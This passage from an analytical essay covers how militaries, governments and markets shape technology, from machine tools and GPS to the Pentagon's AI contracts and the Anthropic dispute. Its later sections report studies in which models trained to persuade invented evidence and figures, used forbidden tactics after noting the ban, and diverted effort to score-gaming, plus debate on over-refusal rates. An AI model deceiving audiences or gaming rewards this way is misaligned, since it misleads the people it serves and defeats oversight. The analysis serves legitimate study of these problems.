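The Air Force's requirements also shaped the software. It paid for APT, a programming language that could describe parts so complex that the cutter had to move along five axes at once. APT became the industry's standard, but in its early years it needed a computer that few small shops could afford. At the end of the 1970s, numerically controlled machines still made up only about 2% of American machine tools. That figure understates their importance, since each could do the work of several older machines, but most small shops still did without them.

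When programming moved to an office, many machinists lost the part of the job that took the most judgement. Managers still needed their skill, because somebody had to notice a mistake in the program or a tool about to break. General Electric had so much trouble with the new machines at its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, that in the late 1960s it let groups of machinists organise the work themselves. Noble presents the experiment as a success that managers ended because it threatened their authority.

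Noble's critics think he makes record-playback look better than it was. It copied the machinist's mistakes along with his skill, the tape was hard to edit, and a machinist had to cut the first part by hand, which was close to impossible for some wing surfaces. J. Francis Reintjes, who directed the MIT laboratory for much of this period, presents numerical control as an answer to that engineering problem in his history of the project (1991). He had an interest in defending the laboratory, but the problem was real. It explains the Air Force's choice better than it explains why a firm making simple brackets had to choose between a five-axis machine and none.

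Another criticism is that numerical control did not by its nature take skill away from machinists, because its effects varied from place to place. A 1983 comparison of British and West German factories by Gert Hartmann, Arndt Sorge and colleagues found that the German ones left more of the programming to machinists. Maryellen Kelley's survey of American plants (1990) found that operators in many of them, especially small ones, also wrote programs. The loss of skill therefore depended a good deal on how managers and unions used the machines, and on training systems.

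Noble's evidence is stronger on the small shops. In the 1970s, microprocessors made the controls cheap, and Japanese manufacturers led by Fanuc sold simpler machines to small and medium-sized firms. In the 1980s they took a large share of the American market. Small shops had needed such machines all along. American manufacturers could have tried to meet that need earlier, but the Air Force and its contractors were better customers.

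### GPS

Military spending served civilians much better with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The US Air Force launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 to help ships, aircraft and soldiers find their position. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. Afterward, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system once it was ready.

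The US military worried that enemies would use GPS too. From 1990 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, under a policy called Selective Availability, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. A driver could tell which neighbourhood he was in but not always which street. During the Gulf War the army had too few military receivers and gave many soldiers civilian ones, so the military had to turn the degradation off. Meanwhile the US Coast Guard, another part of the same government, began broadcasting corrections to counteract the degradation for ships.

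In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals within ten years, and he did so in May 2000. Existing civilian receivers immediately became up to ten times more accurate. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region, and Europe was planning a rival system. The research institute RTI estimated in 2019 that GPS had brought the American economy about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s.

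GPS suited civilians because they and soldiers both needed to know their position, and because each additional user added no cost. Wing panels and brackets required different designs, and somebody had to pay for the second one. Even with GPS, the military's one special requirement made civilian receivers worse for ten years. Civilians were not customers and had no payments to withhold, so they got the requirement removed through the president. GPS also guides bombs, so premise 5 fails here too.

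### "Minimal refusal rates"

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it redacted, which the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". These became the basis of the AI tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

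One of the documents sets out what OpenAI was to deliver, including models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely decline to do what someone asks. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a separate page signed on 6 February 2026 shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of the contract with the same number.

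OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. Its spokesman said the document appeared to be a Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of those it received was marked "draft", and a government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and some days later said the document was not the final version. The government promised to provide the correct one but gave no date. OpenAI's classified-network contract, signed on 27 February, has a section with the same heading, but the government has redacted the text.

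Outsiders therefore cannot tell what OpenAI agreed to, but OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, which shows what the customer wanted.

Government agencies can reasonably want fewer refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for an airstrike, which is sensible for the public but useless to an air force. In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But a refusal rate counts good and bad refusals together. If officers make 1,000 requests, and a model refuses the 50 it should refuse along with 30 harmless ones, its refusal rate is 8%. A model with better judgement could refuse only the 50, lowering the rate to 5%. To reach 1%, it would have to carry out at least 40 requests that it should refuse.

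### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic began supplying Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies in 2024, and later supplied a special version called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute that followed. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

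Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. The first argument concerns the customer's own needs as well as other people's, because an autonomous weapon's mistakes endanger soldiers too.

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

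Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

An ordinary customer who disagrees with a supplier can only take its own business elsewhere. Suppose a contract brings a company $20 million a year in profit, and its owners would give up as much as $50 million to keep a safeguard the customer wants removed. They would refuse to remove it. But if the customer could also threaten $200 million of profit from other buyers, and the owners thought the threat had an even chance of surviving in court, refusing would cost them $120 million on average, so they would give way.

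Anthropic did not give way, though it told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This is some of the best evidence against the theory that competitive pressure alone determines the values built into AI systems, because the company kept a costly limit when a rival was ready to take the work. Its stand may also have won it customers and recruits, but it could hardly have expected them to make up for losses that large.

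### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI made its own deal the same day. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists Anthropic's two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it had asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms and that it opposed calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The contract passages OpenAI published are weaker than the list. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and rule out using it to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A change in that policy could therefore change the limit. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, but in the published passages only the directive on autonomous weapons is dated.

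After criticism, OpenAI and the government added wording on 2 March that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. Several former officials remained unconvinced. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, one called the word "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card", since an agency that collects Americans' data while watching foreigners can say it didn't mean to. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would consider compiling files on citizens to be surveillance. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the full contract.

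OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model than on contractual limits. It runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software and with cleared staff involved, and it says it will not hand over a model without safeguards. A weapon that must work without a connection couldn't use such a system. Anthropic's contract had firmer limits, but once the Pentagon had Claude Gov on its own networks, Anthropic could neither see what officers asked nor stop them.

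So OpenAI kept more power to interfere with a model in use than Anthropic ever had, and the Pentagon accepted it. This suggests that the Pentagon objected mainly to Anthropic's claim to decide which uses were acceptable. The government has since restricted suppliers' technical control as well. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on.

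### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. Lin also pointed out that the day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written to Amodei that "we are very close" to a deal. She thought officials who really feared sabotage would hardly have done that.

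On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon could doubt whether Claude would perform when needed, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it, these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Constantin reports that she read the law as aimed at hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

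The evidence for Katsas's argument is weaker than he suggests in his summary. According to Lin, the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial model when it encountered the refusals, and Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The government's stronger point is Michael's statement that Anthropic's leaders once told him officials would have to phone the company for an exception to either limit, which no commander would want to do during a missile attack.

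Katsas's reasoning matters beyond this dispute because he treats the values a company trains into its model as part of the risk, even when the company has published them. All the large AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. If the ruling stands, a company that wants government work has a reason to train fewer restrictions into its models, or at least to announce fewer.

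On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, according to Michael in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He added that users of one military system liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Another official told Vincent that he pays for Claude himself and does in twenty minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. He was complaining mostly about restrictions on what he could build on those systems, so his account is weak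 evidence about which model is better. But he had no say in which models the Pentagon bought, and its suppliers lost no money because of his preference.

### Governments and political values

Governments have also begun to specify the political values of models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and its main example of ideology to be excluded is diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt or specification. The order covers only what the government buys, so a company can decline the business or make a separate version for the government.

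China's requirement that models uphold "core socialist values" reaches much further, because it applies to generative AI offered to the public. The August 2023 rules that contain it also ban content that undermines state power or national unity. A technical standard issued in 2024 sets numerical thresholds for compliance. Developers need one bank of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

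This is a better measure than "minimal refusal rates" because it counts the two kinds of mistake separately. It also shows how completely a state can decide a value when it wants to. Chinese companies compete hard on price and ability, but a company that wants to stay in business cannot attract users by being franker than its rivals about the Communist Party. When a rule binds every competitor, they no longer compete on what it covers, whether the rule is good or bad.

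American suppliers can more easily make separate military and civilian versions because adapting a finished model costs far less than training a new one. An AI company can sell one version to the Pentagon and another to the public in the same month, whereas small shops had to wait two decades for a machine tool that suited them. The military is therefore less likely to shape civilian AI products the way the Air Force shaped civilian machine tools. That influence would return if companies decided that a single version was simpler, or if the government punished them for what the civilian version would not do.

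### Who should decide

Many people would say that Anthropic had no business setting limits, because voters can remove a president but never elected Amodei or Altman. If every supplier sets its own rules, what an army may do depends on which company won the contract, and a company could refuse something lawful that would have saved lives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Katsas, who wrote that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Some critics of military AI are also uneasy about companies setting the limits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, worries that "minimal refusal" means few safeguards or none, but she also told The Intercept that private corporations should not make decisions in war that are a state's responsibility.

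This is a strong argument about military operations, and Amodei accepts much of it, having written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It is weaker as a defence of "all lawful purposes", because the officials who want to use a system often decide, sometimes in secret, what the law permits. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data on Americans and searched it without warrants, with its lawyers' approval, and few voters could have known. An elected legislature could settle the matter openly by writing Anthropic's two limits into law or rejecting them, and then no company would need to take a position.

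A government's right to decide what its army does also does not oblige a particular company to help. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but she found that its attempt to ruin a supplier that had refused was unlawful. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their own companies stood to gain from the dispute.

The democratic argument also undermines the argument from builders' needs. If elected governments should decide how armies use AI, then premise 2 ought to be false for military systems, and people have to rely on elections, courts and legislatures rather than on builders or markets. Americans at least have those institutions, but a foreigner whom the Pentagon watches or targets is not a customer and can't vote in American elections. The limits on surveillance that Anthropic defended and OpenAI published also protect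 only Americans.

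## A theorem and an experiment on competing AI models

Doctors and shoppers can usually choose among several AI systems, unlike a foreigner watched by the Pentagon, who has no say in which AI the Pentagon uses. If premise 3 is right and competition rewards builders who meet users' needs, that choice should protect people even when they can't trust any single company. Two research results on this question seem to conflict. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, proved that a user with several biased AI advisers can do nearly as well as if one of them were perfectly aligned with her interests. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained AI models to win over simulated customers, voters and readers, and in most cases the models became less honest.

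### A mix of biased advisers

Collina and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who must choose an action *a*. The action's value to her, *u*(*a*, *y*), is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on facts *y* she doesn't fully know, such as what is wrong with a patient. She can consult *k* AI advisers that have information she lacks. Each adviser's maker has its own interest in what she does, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) is the value of her action to maker *i*.

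The theorem needs one condition on these interests. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the facts

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*.

In words, some weighted mix of the makers' interests, moved up or down by a constant, always comes within *ε* of Alice's, even if no single maker's interests are close to hers. Mathematicians call the set of all such mixes the convex hull of the makers' interests.

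Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with drug companies that sponsor medical advisers. Suppose each of two companies values a treatment at its true benefit to the patient, plus 0.2 if the drug is its own. One patient would get a benefit of 0.5 from drug A and 0.6 from drug B. The maker of A values them at 0.7 and 0.6, so it prefers the worse drug. The maker of B values them at 0.5 and 0.8. The average of the two makers' values is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, which is the true benefit plus 0.1 in both cases. The extra 0.1 is the same for every patient, so with *c* = −0.1 the mix matches the doctor's interests exactly and *ε* is zero.

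The makers first commit to how their advisers behave, much as a company does when it releases a model, and Alice then makes the best use of them she can. Collina and colleagues study equilibria, in which no maker would gain by changing its adviser while the others kept theirs. In any equilibrium, each maker could switch to the adviser that serves Alice best, and she would follow its advice. Since no maker would gain by switching, the equilibrium outcome must be at least as good for each maker as the outcome of the best advice. It must also be at least as good by any weighted mix of the makers' interests. Alice's interests are within *ε* of such a mix, so the equilibrium outcome can be at most 2*ε* worse for her than the best advice, with one *ε* for each of the two outcomes compared.

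They prove this for three situations:

- Alice consults every adviser, and a perfectly aligned adviser could have shown her the best action. She then comes within 2*ε* of the best possible result in every equilibrium.
- An aligned adviser could only have given her a good estimate of each action's value. Alice still does nearly as well if she reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the better actions, though the guarantee has additional error terms and depends on how her information overlaps with the advisers'.
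- Alice tests all the advisers in advance and then uses only the one that serves her best on average, as an employer might before signing a contract. She comes within 2*ε* of what an aligned adviser would have given her, with no assumption about how much such an adviser could teach her.

This works only if the makers respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show why with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor always prefers a conviction, the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, and their interests add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because an uninformed judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough for the judge to acquit all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, no better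 than if she had convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer. So asking several biased chatbots the same question is not enough if their makers designed them without considering their rivals.

### Advice that no maker profits from

If the example also includes a generic drug that neither company sells, no constant can correct all three values, because the average of the two makers overstates each branded drug by 0.1 but gets the generic right. The best constant, *c* = −0.05, leaves the branded drugs 0.05 too high and the generic 0.05 too low. This makes *ε* 0.05, and the doctor's patients could lose up to 0.1 on average.

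The makers' incentives explain the size of the loss. For some patients, the generic is worth 0.6 and each branded drug 0.5. Each maker values its own drug at 0.7 for these patients, its rival's at 0.5 and the generic at 0.6. A maker that expects to win half of them averages 0.6 if nobody mentions the generic, so it gains nothing by recommending the generic. It would gain if the generic were worth more than 0.6.

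More drugmakers would reduce the problem. With ten companies, each with its own drug, the average overstates each branded drug by only 0.02, and *ε* falls to 0.01.

An assistant's advice to log off resembles the generic, because makers that depend on engagement don't profit from it. But more companies may not help here, because a user still chatting at two in the morning is choosing between carrying on and going to bed, not between rival assistants. If every maker adds 0.2 to the value of carrying on, every weighted mix of their values does too. Adding the best constant still leaves an error of 0.1, and the user could lose up to 0.2 whether there are two makers or a hundred. For example, if going to bed is worth 0.6 to her and carrying on 0.45, every maker values carrying on at 0.65 and has no reason to tell her to stop.

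In theory, one maker with no stake in engagement would be enough to solve this. The mix could put all its weight on that maker, *ε* would be zero, and the user would go to it for advice unless the others matched it. So variety in how companies make money matters more than the number of companies. A fifth assistant funded by advertising adds little protection of this kind if the first four are funded the same way.

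### Do real models satisfy the condition?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on moral judgements, film ratings and opinion surveys. For the moral judgements, they took 1,000 scenarios from a collection called ETHICS and had GPT-4.1 mini score them as an ordinary person would. These scores stood in for the user's values. They rephrased the prompt in 100 ways to create 100 slightly wrong advisers. The best weighted mix of the advisers had a squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single adviser.

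For films, the target was real people's average ratings, and the best mixes cut the error by 71 to 75%. A simple average did worse than the best single adviser, so the weights matter. On Santurkar and colleagues' American survey data, mixes of nine models' answers came closer to individual respondents than the best single model. Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and much of the user's gain usually came from adding a second adviser.

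I would not conclude from this that the AI market satisfies the condition. 

The rephrased prompts all had the same target, and their errors tended to cancel because they went in different directions. Errors caused by companies' commercial interests may all go in the same direction, as in the example of the late-night chat. The tests also compare models' opinions with people's, while the theorem is about what the makers want people to do, which nobody has measured.

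The theorem also assumes only one user, or many users who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who differ. If companies can tailor their assistants to each person, every user gets nearly what an aligned assistant would have given her, under a condition like the original one. If each company must offer everyone the same model, as with a model that anyone can download, the guarantee can fail completely. In the paper's example, each of two companies would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. A public model would inform both, so both companies say nothing useful. With personal assistants, each company informs its favoured user, and both users learn the truth.

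### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou tested models on winning over an audience rather than advising a user. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

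For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, each picked the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the message most of them picked. The other also taught it to predict their comments on both messages. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check for dishonest content.

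The table gives the share of contests the trained model won, where 50% would mean training made no difference. The last three columns show how many messages GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation in the sales job and for invented numbers in the other two.

| Job and model | Trained on | Contests won | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | choices | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
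| Sales, Qwen | choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | choices | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| Elections, Qwen | choices and comments | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | choices | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections, Llama | choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
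| Social media, Qwen | choices | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% |
| Social media, Qwen | choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | choices | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% |
| Social media, Llama | choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Dishonest content became more common in ten of the twelve cases, although nobody had asked for it. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post gave the number as 80. In another, a sales pitch promised a silicone watch case, although the product description did not mention silicone.

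The relative changes make the effects look larger than they are. The 189% increase is a rise from about 17 to 48 posts per thousand, which is still substantial. The 57% increase in sales is a rise from about nine to fifteen pitches out of 1,024.

### The headline numbers

El and Zou's abstract pairs each gain in competitive success with a rise in harmful content, but two of the three pairs combine results from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from the Llama model trained on choices alone, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from the Llama model that was also trained on comments.

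For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. The gain is Llama's, while both rises come from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose more, by 26.2%, and its populist rhetoric rose less, by 8.5%. The social media figures do all come from the same model and method.

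The abstract also compares two kinds of percentage. The gains are percentage points above an even split, while the rises in harmful content are relative increases from a small starting figure. The Llama model behind the 14.0% figure won 5.9 more contests per hundred and misrepresented about 0.3 more products per hundred.

Even that small rise is doubtful. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, the check flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after this training, so the whole 14.0% rise comes from the third.

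The categories are also rough. GPT-4o counted any number that wasn't in the source as disinformation, so it would flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a lie that contained no numbers. It counted phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people" as populism, which is more a matter of style than honesty.

### How firm is the result?

Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate without winning noticeably more customers. On social media, Llama won more readers while inventing fewer numbers. It had started out inventing far more than Qwen, but after training on comments the two models ended up at similar rates, around 5%. This may be because the audience rewarded a style of post that happened to contain more invented numbers than Qwen's original posts and fewer than Llama's.

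El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by more on average, and misrepresentation and populism again increased. But campaign statements did not contain more invented numbers on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the audience as well as the pressure to win.

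Real people shared the simulated audience's preference. El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% in simulation. Only 38 people made those choices, so the result is less certain than 925 independent answers would be. The participants said only which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so their choices support the finding that training made the pitches more persuasive but don't show whether the pitches were honest.

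Every contest also forced the audience to pick one of two messages, whereas a real customer can choose to buy nothing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. After a sales pitch, 75% of the simulated customers kept considering the purchase, compared with 45% of the real ones. A model that learns from simulated customers may therefore learn to push harder than real customers would tolerate.

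### Later experiments

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) is a stronger test of El and Zou's idea. It used historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, with a small Qwen model as the prosecutor and a larger one as the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made made-up claims easier to identify than in a sales pitch. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved the juror toward a conviction.

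When the juror started out sceptical, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after it. By the end of training, it invented evidence in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a sceptical one. This effect is much larger than the one El and Zou found, perhaps because the training rewarded persuasion more directly and lasted longer. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with success, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

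Instructions forbidding dishonest tactics did not solve the problem. Some prosecutors noted in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it. Wei and colleagues also taught models to recognise invented evidence. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but kept inventing evidence. Subtracting points for each dishonest tactic worked better, cutting such tactics by more than half, but training then made the models only about 26 to 27% more persuasive. If only one company applied this penalty, it would give up some of its persuasive advantage to less scrupulous rivals.

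Other results are less alarming. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that training customer service models to favour the company did not significantly increase their lying, while training for honesty reduced it. The study covered only a few small models. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents often deceived without being told to. Explicit permission to deceive made them lie more, but they did not win more often.

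### Who can check the advice

The theorem and the experiments don't contradict each other, because their users know different things. In the theorem, Alice may not know whether a particular answer is true, but she knows how well she would do by relying on each adviser, so a maker can win her only by serving her. El and Zou's audience saw only two messages and could not look up the product or the article. It therefore couldn't check the messages' accuracy, and a model could win by sounding better.

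The makers' interests differ too. Each drug company in the example wants its own drug to sell but also prefers treatments that work. El and Zou's sellers gain only from being chosen. Suppose two such sellers each value their own sale at 1 and a rival's at 0, whatever the product's quality, and the products are worth between 0.2 and 0.8 to the buyer. An equal mix of the sellers' interests is always 0.5, which can differ from a product's value to the buyer by up to 0.3, so *ε* is 0.3. The theorem then guarantees only that the buyer does at most 0.6 worse than she would have with the best advice, so she could end up with the worst product on offer.

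So the theorem implicitly relies on something like premise 1, that builders share users' needs. At least one builder has to care whether the treatment works, even if only because it fears losing disappointed customers.

If this explanation is right, models should become more honest when dishonesty loses them customers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in a simulated marketplace where AI merchants wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants' fabrication rates were 63 to 80%, even when they were instructed to be honest. The platform couldn't check the products, but it could count complaints, so Yang and colleagues had it lower a merchant's rating, and therefore its sales, when complaints exceeded the number an honest seller would get by mistake. The penalty was steeper for merchants with high ratings, because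 buyers check trusted sellers less.

Fabrication fell sharply in every model tested once it reduced sales. But the AI merchants also needed a short note after each drop in their rating, telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. Describing the rating system in the prompt was not enough. A human seller would probably have connected the lower rating to the fabrication without a note, so markets may discipline AI sellers less reliably than economists would expect.

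Without such a penalty, exaggeration can ruin the market's information for everyone. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents instructed only to compete rewrote the descriptions of real software tools. With every model tested, the descriptions came to claim more than the tools could do. With one model, they became so unreliable that buyers chose tools by their position in the list.

Markets for AI assistants contain both kinds of user. A firm that tries three coding assistants on its own software for a month and buys the best resembles Alice. Voters on LM Arena are more like El and Zou's audience, as were the ChatGPT users whose choices helped train GPT-4o. The same person can resemble Alice when asking for code and that audience when asking about a family quarrel.

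Even a user as well informed as Alice looks after only herself. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which companies' AI agents divert computing power from useful work to tasks that only earn them a good score. Market prices restrain this at first. As agents do less useful work, companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, so agents whose goals include profit return to it.

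But in Pinter's model, diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every company. The disaster would destroy profits but not change the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to them and increases diversion. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Each company contributes so little to the overall risk that it treats the risk as fixed when deciding how much AI to install, and under some conditions all of them would be better off installing a little less. Pinter asked AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion for now, but those answers are closer to opinions from the agents themselves than to measurements.

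## What has turned designs back toward user interests

Even when restraint would benefit every company, none may be willing to go first. A law can solve this problem by binding them all at once, as it did for American car makers in the 1960s. Their history is a good test of the claim that competitive pressure determines everything. Drivers needed crash protection as much in 1956 as in 1968, but the cars they could buy changed a great deal in between.

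### Did safety fail to sell?

By the end of 1954, researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown out of a car in a crash more than doubled a person's risk of significant injury. Many drivers believed it was safer to be thrown clear. Ford used the research in its 1956 models, with the support of Robert McNamara, who ran its main car division. It fitted stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the impact, offered seat belts and padding as extras, and spent about a third of a larger advertising budget on promoting safety.

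Within months Ford went back to advertising style and horsepower, and much of the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note on one of the advertisements from The Henry Ford museum, also reports that the safety campaign did not raise sales.

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US transport department, disputes this. Ford reported that one buyer in seven ordered belts. By comparison, only 4% of buyers ordered power steering and 25% an automatic transmission in the first years those options were offered. Ford's market share also rose from 27.6% to 28.4% in a year when the industry's sales fell by about a quarter.

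These figures show that Ford's emphasis on safety did not ruin its sales, but not that it sold many cars. Ronan also gives a lower figure for seat belts, 11.2% of Ford's 1956 models. General Motors' market share stayed the same that year while Chrysler's fell by 1.3 points, so Ford may have gained from Chrysler's troubles rather than from safety.

For a few months, competition worked as premise 3 predicts. General Motors had planned not to offer belts but began offering them soon after Ford's campaign started. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), it is still disputed why Ford then gave up. Ford's executives blamed falling sales. The lawyer Ralph Nader later wrote that General Motors had pressed its former executives at Ford to end the campaign, because talk of crashes put people off cars in general. If he was right, a rival used its influence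 to stop competition over safety.

Buyers also could not tell a good seat belt from a bad one by looking at it. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, two thirds failed.

### What changed by 1968

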